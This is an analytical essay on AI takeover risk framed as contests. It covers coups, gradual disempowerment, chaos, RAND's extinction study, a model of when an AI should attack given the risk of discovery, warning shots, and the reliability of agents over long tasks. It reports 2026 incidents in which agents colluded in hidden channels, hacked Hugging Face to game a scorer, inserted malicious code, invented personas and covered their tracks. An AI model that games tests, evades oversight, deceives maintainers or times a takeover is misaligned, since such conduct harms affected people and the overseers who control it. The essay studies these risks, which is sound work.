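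***AI 2027*** (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI. Its two endings diverge when a committee decides whether to keep using a system that appears to be working against its developers. In one, the committee slows down and humans keep control. In the other, it continues, and the AI systems gain trust, factories and political influence until humans can no longer resist them.

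The conflict in *AI 2027* depends on a single human decision. More such decisions would lower humans' chances if a careless choice could not be reversed. A committee that chooses caution 60% of the time would make three cautious choices in a row only 22% of the time. But if one cautious choice were enough for humans to win, three decisions would give them a 94% chance.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a few people, or even one, could seize power by using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials a coup normally needs. They warn about systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and about a group with sole access to the most capable systems. Humans would still be in charge, so this would not be an AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a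 separate risk.

Like other coups, this one succeeds by ending before the stronger side can respond. Each soldier who receives an order might refuse it, so replacing soldiers with AI removes many of the events that can stop a coup. It also leaves fewer people who could inform on the plot. If each member has a 2% chance of informing, a plot of five people leaks about 10% of the time. The government has a better chance if the AI systems may refuse illegal orders, or if the group must also defeat AI systems it doesn't control.

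*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans could lose control without any attack or coordinated plan. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, companies that refused to replace people would lose to competitors that did.

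The scenario in which organisations replace people with machines one choice at a time has the most events and depends the least on luck. If organisations make a thousand separate choices between a person and a machine, and the machine has a 55% chance of being chosen each time, they will almost certainly choose machines more often than people. The choices are also linked, because companies can spend the money they gain from automation on lobbying for more automation, which makes later choices more favourable to machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) agrees that no single agent or event defines this kind of risk, but adds that the damage may build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

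The same arithmetic would favour humans if a law or a change in public opinion reduced the machine's chance in each choice from 55% to 45%. Much therefore depends on whether people resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it. He expects conflict over AI to make the process branch, reverse or suddenly change direction, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. He calls such a break in society, caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, a "social singularity".

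Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken. People might use the state to protect their jobs, for example, while companies used their growing wealth to influence the state. Jedlička relies mainly on historical parallels, which he calls heuristic, so his case shows that resistance is likely but not that it would succeed. If he is right about sudden changes, the outcome of a process of thousands of small choices could still depend on a few political struggles.

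### Does intelligence pay only on average?

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so better thinking quickly leads to wins. Real decisions involve much more luck. A clever investor or general makes better choices on average, but may need to make many of them before the advantage shows in their results. Critics of the Stockfish argument therefore say that a struggle for control of the world could be too short for superior intelligence to make a difference.

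In poker, the AI Libratus had only a tiny edge over the professionals in any one hand. If one event with that much luck decided a conflict, a superhuman AI would have little more than an even chance of winning. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who write that in both poker and warfare, the best moves reliably improve the chance of success even though the outcome remains uncertain.

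Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, summarised in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They claim that detailed thinking helps most with short-term goals, and that over longer periods the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI.

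The Swedish data only weakly support that conclusion. Politicians and executives also need charm and other skills, and voters or employers may trade one ability for another. AI Impacts makes this objection and argues that unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without removing it. Even a small benefit would let the AI win if it applied to many independent decisions.

### The limits of foresight

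In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start soon become large. AI Impacts, a research group, demonstrates this with a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces between three round discs. A small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it leaves a disc, and the error grows as the ball travels. If the discs have radius R and are at least L apart, the error at the next disc is at least 2L/R times as large. With a radius of 2 centimetres and a gap of 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce.

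Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Knowing it to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, would add only about eight more, because the error would pass 2 centimetres at the twelfth bounce. No amount of intelligence changes this, because the limit is the measurement, not the calculation. AI Impacts concludes that an AI could not carry out a plan in which one odd remark leads through a long chain of accidents to world domination.

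A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replies that a capable AI would look for plans that do not require it to predict unpredictable events. Good pinball players do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps where its path is easy to foresee. By regaining control after each shot, they replace one long unpredictable sequence with many short events in which they have an edge.

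*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaos ruled out successful planning by an AI, it would also rule out successful planning by humans. People can sometimes control what they cannot predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. For chaos to protect humanity, every route to a takeover would have to pass through something that an AI could not predict, control or avoid.

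Humans also do not seem to be at the limit of foresight. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of these amateurs had no special knowledge of the subjects. If people differ this much, an AI could plausibly predict further ahead than any of them, though the tournament does not show how much further.

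### Slow work and the difficulty of extinction

Experiments, construction and transport take time however fast an AI can think. Kraus doubts that even a superhuman system could quickly develop the new technology that Sable uses. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a system would learn more from existing data, rely on simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Both sides expect some delay but disagree about its length.

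The longer a secret plan takes, the more chances humans have to discover it. If the daily risk of discovery is 0.5%, a plan that takes two months has a 74% chance of staying hidden, while one that takes two years has less than a 3% chance. But if people already trust the AI with money and machinery, it may be able to carry out the slow parts of its plan openly.

People also disagree about how soon AI would be trusted with important tasks. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, responds to the view that caution will keep AI out of high-stakes work for decades. It describes how an untested update made the chatbot Grok produce violent abuse for hours. Grok soon returned, and millions of people kept relying on it for facts. This is evidence that people use AI carelessly, although answering questions online is far less critical than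 running a power station or an army.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that disease and climate change could cause extinction in principle but would be "immensely challenging" to carry out.

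RAND found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems involved, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance, an AI would meet them all about 6% of the time. But they may not be independent, since a more capable system would be better at the last three. RAND's Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI that meets all four, even by accident.

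The difficulty comes largely from how the results of separate events combine to decide the outcome. An AI that wants to kill everyone must succeed everywhere, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. When the AI has to win every event, adding more events strongly favours humans. If each of 1,000 isolated communities had an independent 1% chance of surviving, at least one would survive more than 99.9% of the time.

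*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. The comparison understates the force involved, since a German army had already invaded. But conquerors usually win by persuading people that resistance is hopeless, which may take only a few decisive events.

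After that, according to the reply, an AI could take its time and use any method to cause extinction. Another criticism in the reply is that RAND considered only three methods. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that sudden extinction would be difficult, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could take control.

### Choosing when and how to fight

In a sport, someone else sets the length of the match, but an AI might be able to choose both the time and the kind of contest. If it were weaker than humans, it would do better with a short surprise attack. If it had a reliable edge but few resources, its main danger would be running out of them early, so it would do better to build up a reserve before any open conflict. In Karnofsky's scenario, humans provide that reserve because AI systems are profitable to run.

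Waiting is also risky. Suppose an AI would have a 30% chance of winning if it attacked now, and that this chance rises by ten percentage points a year up to 90%. Each year, humans might also discover its intentions or replace it with a newer system, after which it could no longer attack.

| Yearly risk of discovery or replacement | Best time to attack | AI's overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
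| 10% | After six years | 48% |
| 20% | After one or two years | 32% |
| 30% | At once | 30% |

An AI gains by waiting another year only if the increase in its chance of winning outweighs the risk of losing the opportunity. In the first row, it waits until its advantage reaches its maximum. An attack at that point would succeed 90% of the time, so the conflict itself would look one-sided even though the AI's chance of winning was below 50% at the start.

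Humans currently control the computers that AI systems run on, and they can decide how much authority to give these systems. Kraus suggests using cheap AI models to check the messages and outputs of more capable ones. In the example, raising the yearly risk from 10% to 30% cuts the AI's overall chance of winning from 48% to 30%. It also brings the attack forward by six years, to a point when humans would still have a 70% chance of winning.

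## How many failures could an AI, or its human opponents, afford?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans must win every conflict with a dangerously capable AI, because nobody would be left to try again after a loss. The blogger titotal, who played Stockfish at odds, thinks it is the AI systems that must win every time. He expects a flawed one to attack too early and lose, after which people would restrict all the others.

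### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that developers must get alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, right on the "first critical try". The paper was published by MIRI, the nonprofit that he and Nate Soares run. A try is critical if the system could kill everyone should its goals turn out wrong. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but a serious error with a critical one would leave nobody to try again.

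He thinks researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so there will be several critical tries instead of one. If each of the six developers had an independent 90% chance of getting alignment right, all six would succeed only 53% of the time. He therefore thinks the first safe system would have to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.

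Critics can accept that a critical failure would be final and still think Yudkowsky underrates what developers learn from safer tries. He gives several reasons to doubt those lessons. Some problems may appear only in very capable systems, or return after a first fix. A system must also be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers about its goals. If deception emerges about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of the others will first appear in systems that may already be hiding them.

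### Attacks that come too early

*Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that does not end humanity. titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that such failures are very likely if many AI systems want to take over. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready and gets everyone killed.

In his simplest model, 1,000 AI systems secretly plan to attack. Each needs ten years to prepare but has to estimate that time, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, well before it is ready. With only ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years. The chance that no system attacks before ten years is one in eight with three systems and less than one in 1,000 with ten.

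These figures apply only if the systems make independent errors. If all 1,000 were copies that made the same estimate, the first attack would come too early only half the time. The number of different kinds of AI therefore matters more than the number of copies.

titotal also considers models released over five years, with later ones needing less preparation and judging it better. The median first attack then comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature, because the worst planners have a head start. He calls these simulations illustrative and accepts that the argument fails if AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to unbeatable without an intermediate stage. He doubts that the systems could prevent early attacks by cooperating, since a few irrational ones could ruin any agreement.

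A failed attack makes people safer only if they respond to it. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each later attempt, by a more capable system, is twice as likely to succeed as the one before.

| Attempts before people prevent any more | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 7 | 82% |

titotal expects people to act early in such a series. He points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for two decades, and that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for just as long. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a slower response. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Will there be warning shots?*, they suggest that each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last, so people will treat it as old news until one works.

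The response may also depend on what governments have prepared. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that a crisis can make new policy possible, but that governments often adopt whatever is ready and seems easy. If nobody has drafted an effective restriction before a warning shot, governments may respond to public fear with one that doesn't work.

### How reliable are AI agents over many steps?

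An AI agent works through a task by itself, often over many steps. The nonprofit METR tests how long a task such agents can complete, measuring length by the time a skilled human would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it completes short tasks more reliably.

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains how this relates to the 80% horizon by assuming a constant failure rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it completes both 25% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with an 80% chance at each of three equally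 long tasks completes all three 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

The measured gap is wider. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR's estimates on one set of tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, about a tenth as long.

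In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant failure rate in favour of a curve where the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k, with T as the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The best-fitting k was about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for humans. The table applies both versions to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

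| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 0.3% | 8% |

Neither version predicts 27 minutes. Ord found the gap for this model puzzling, though data on any single model are noisy. He notes that METR's curve fits about as well as the one he prefers but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Estimates of an agent's reliability are therefore very uncertain for very long plans, and for short ones in which any error would be fatal.

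The failure rate may only appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant during every task, but across all tasks its 50% horizon is 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The rate seems to fall because the agent fails nearly all the long tasks in the harder half, so most of its successes on long tasks are in the easier half.

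Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a time-horizon curve with k below 1 cannot distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same tasks can help. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, an agent succeeds in both of two runs of a 90-minute task as often as it succeeds in one run of a 180-minute task. In the example above, both happen 39% of the time. If failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, two successes on the 90-minute task are more common than one success on the 180-minute task.

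In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for five leading models in the older of two datasets. These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. If the differences are mainly between tasks, an AI that could choose its own plan might be much more reliable than its average, because it could keep to the kinds of work it does well.

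### Small gains over a long chain

A small improvement at each step greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for a chain of steps that each have the same independent chance of success. Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chance that ten attempts at 32 steps all fail |
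|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 14 | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 34 | 52% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 69 | 72% | under 0.001% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. AI agents completed it in 3 of 10 runs and later in 6 of 10. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, these results would imply success rates of about 96.3% per step at first and 98.4% later. The number of runs is small, though. If two agents each had a 45% chance of completing a run and made ten runs each, the second would complete at least three more than the first about 13% of the time.

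The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. An agent with a 99.9% chance of completing each of 31 steps and a 31% chance of completing one very hard step would finish 30% of its runs, the same as an agent with a 96.3% chance at every step. If the task had another 32 easy steps, the first agent would still finish 29% of its runs, but the second would finish only 9%. The steps aren't independent either, because an early mistake can spoil later work and an early discovery can make it easier. Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of real models changes over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes.

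An agent that can correct its mistakes can make many of them and still succeed. If it has a 90% chance of completing each step and no second attempts, it completes a 32-step task 3% of the time. If it can try each step twice and the attempts are independent, its chance at each step rises to 99% and it completes the task 72% of the time. A failed step in a test usually only wastes time, but in a conflict it might alert the other side. We therefore can't tell from an agent's reliability in tests how many errors it could survive against an opponent.

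### The Hugging Face attack

In 2026, several groups of AI agents attacked real targets without permission. These incidents can be viewed as small contests between the agents and the people responsible for containing them.

The largest began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a hacking test of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it.

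The agents attacked because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, and METR understands that OpenAI had not put this check into use, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. This fits titotal's expectation that capable systems will expose themselves through poor judgement.

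As a group, the agents could survive many failures. METR found that some of them risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. A large group can easily replace a failed member, but as in a coup plot, one careless member can expose the rest.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know, so it is unclear how much any defender did to stop the attack.

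Other activity stayed out of public view for longer. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that in September outside researchers found another message board, with about 18,000 messages, which OpenAI's agents had started in May on a little-known German wiki. OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own internal networks more than once. In Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), agents first break loose inside OpenAI in May and begin hacking other companies in July. The problem had thus been growing for about two months before the public learned of it and had a chance to respond.

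### The UK institute's test runs

The second case is smaller and better documented. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

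In the most serious case, that agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, so it could have kept trying after many refusals. But one discovery by AISI was enough to stop it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

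AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. It is tightening limits on internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking past tests for similar behaviour. It cautions that faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible, and that it cannot be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

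### Did people respond to the warnings?

The response to the Hugging Face attack was stronger than Yudkowsky and Soares's account of warnings becoming old news would suggest, but much weaker than the global ban in titotal's imagined story. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the attack had made agreements between American companies to slow development "more viable". But CBS News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models less than two months after the attack became public.

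OpenAI let researchers from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. Their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. METR has since called for independent investigations into whether particular training caused such behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

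People also disagreed about what the warning meant. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call" about AI agents that cheat and deceive. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, replied that it was evidence of inadequate safeguards, for which the developers were accountable, and not of a will in the software. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, attributes the attack to poor restrictions on the agents and thinks commentators too readily accepted the industry's account of how powerful the agents were.

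A single contest cannot settle this dispute, because either a strong attacker or a weak defence could produce the same breach. Better restrictions would help a great deal against the next attempt if the defence was unusually weak, but less if the agents would have found another way through.

### Why survived failures are weak evidence

NPR reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgement about progress, not a probability. If a takeover needed 20 steps and the agents had completed ten, a 70% chance of success at each remaining step would give them a 3% chance of completing the rest, and a 95% chance at each step would raise that to 60%.

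Even repeated failures are weak evidence of how a system's successor will perform. In the table of 32-step chains, a system with an 80% chance at each step would almost certainly fail ten times in a row. A successor with a 95% chance at each step would probably succeed at least once in its first ten attempts, even though observers of the earlier failures might have concluded that the task was beyond AI. For one unchanging system, ten independent failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26% per attempt. Failures in attempts that are not independent, like those in the AISI runs, are even weaker evidence.

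titotal's argument also implies that early failures are unrepresentative. The first attacker in his model is the one that most overestimates its readiness, and he expects poor planners to be poor fighters as well. Its defeat shows that people can beat a system with bad judgement. It shows much less about one that recognises when it is too weak and waits.

The record of past attempts is also biased if a successful takeover would leave nobody free to study it. Anyone able to examine the record will then find no successful takeovers, whether each attempt had a 1% or a 30% chance of success. The details of an attempt, such as how many barriers it passed and what stopped it, are better evidence of the risk than the fact that people survived.

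Failures help people repair particular weaknesses. AISI can now watch its tests as they run, which should make the same behaviour easier to stop. But KataGo's developers trained it against a known attack, and researchers then found new versions of the attack that worked. Repairing a weakness lowers the next attack's chance of success only if the attacker has no other route nearly as good.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra warns that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". A quiet period afterwards would be hard to interpret. Suppose the chance of a visible incident in a given year is 5% if better safeguards are working, and 20% if AI systems have merely become better at hiding. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a year without an incident raises the chance that the safeguards are working only from 50% to 54%.
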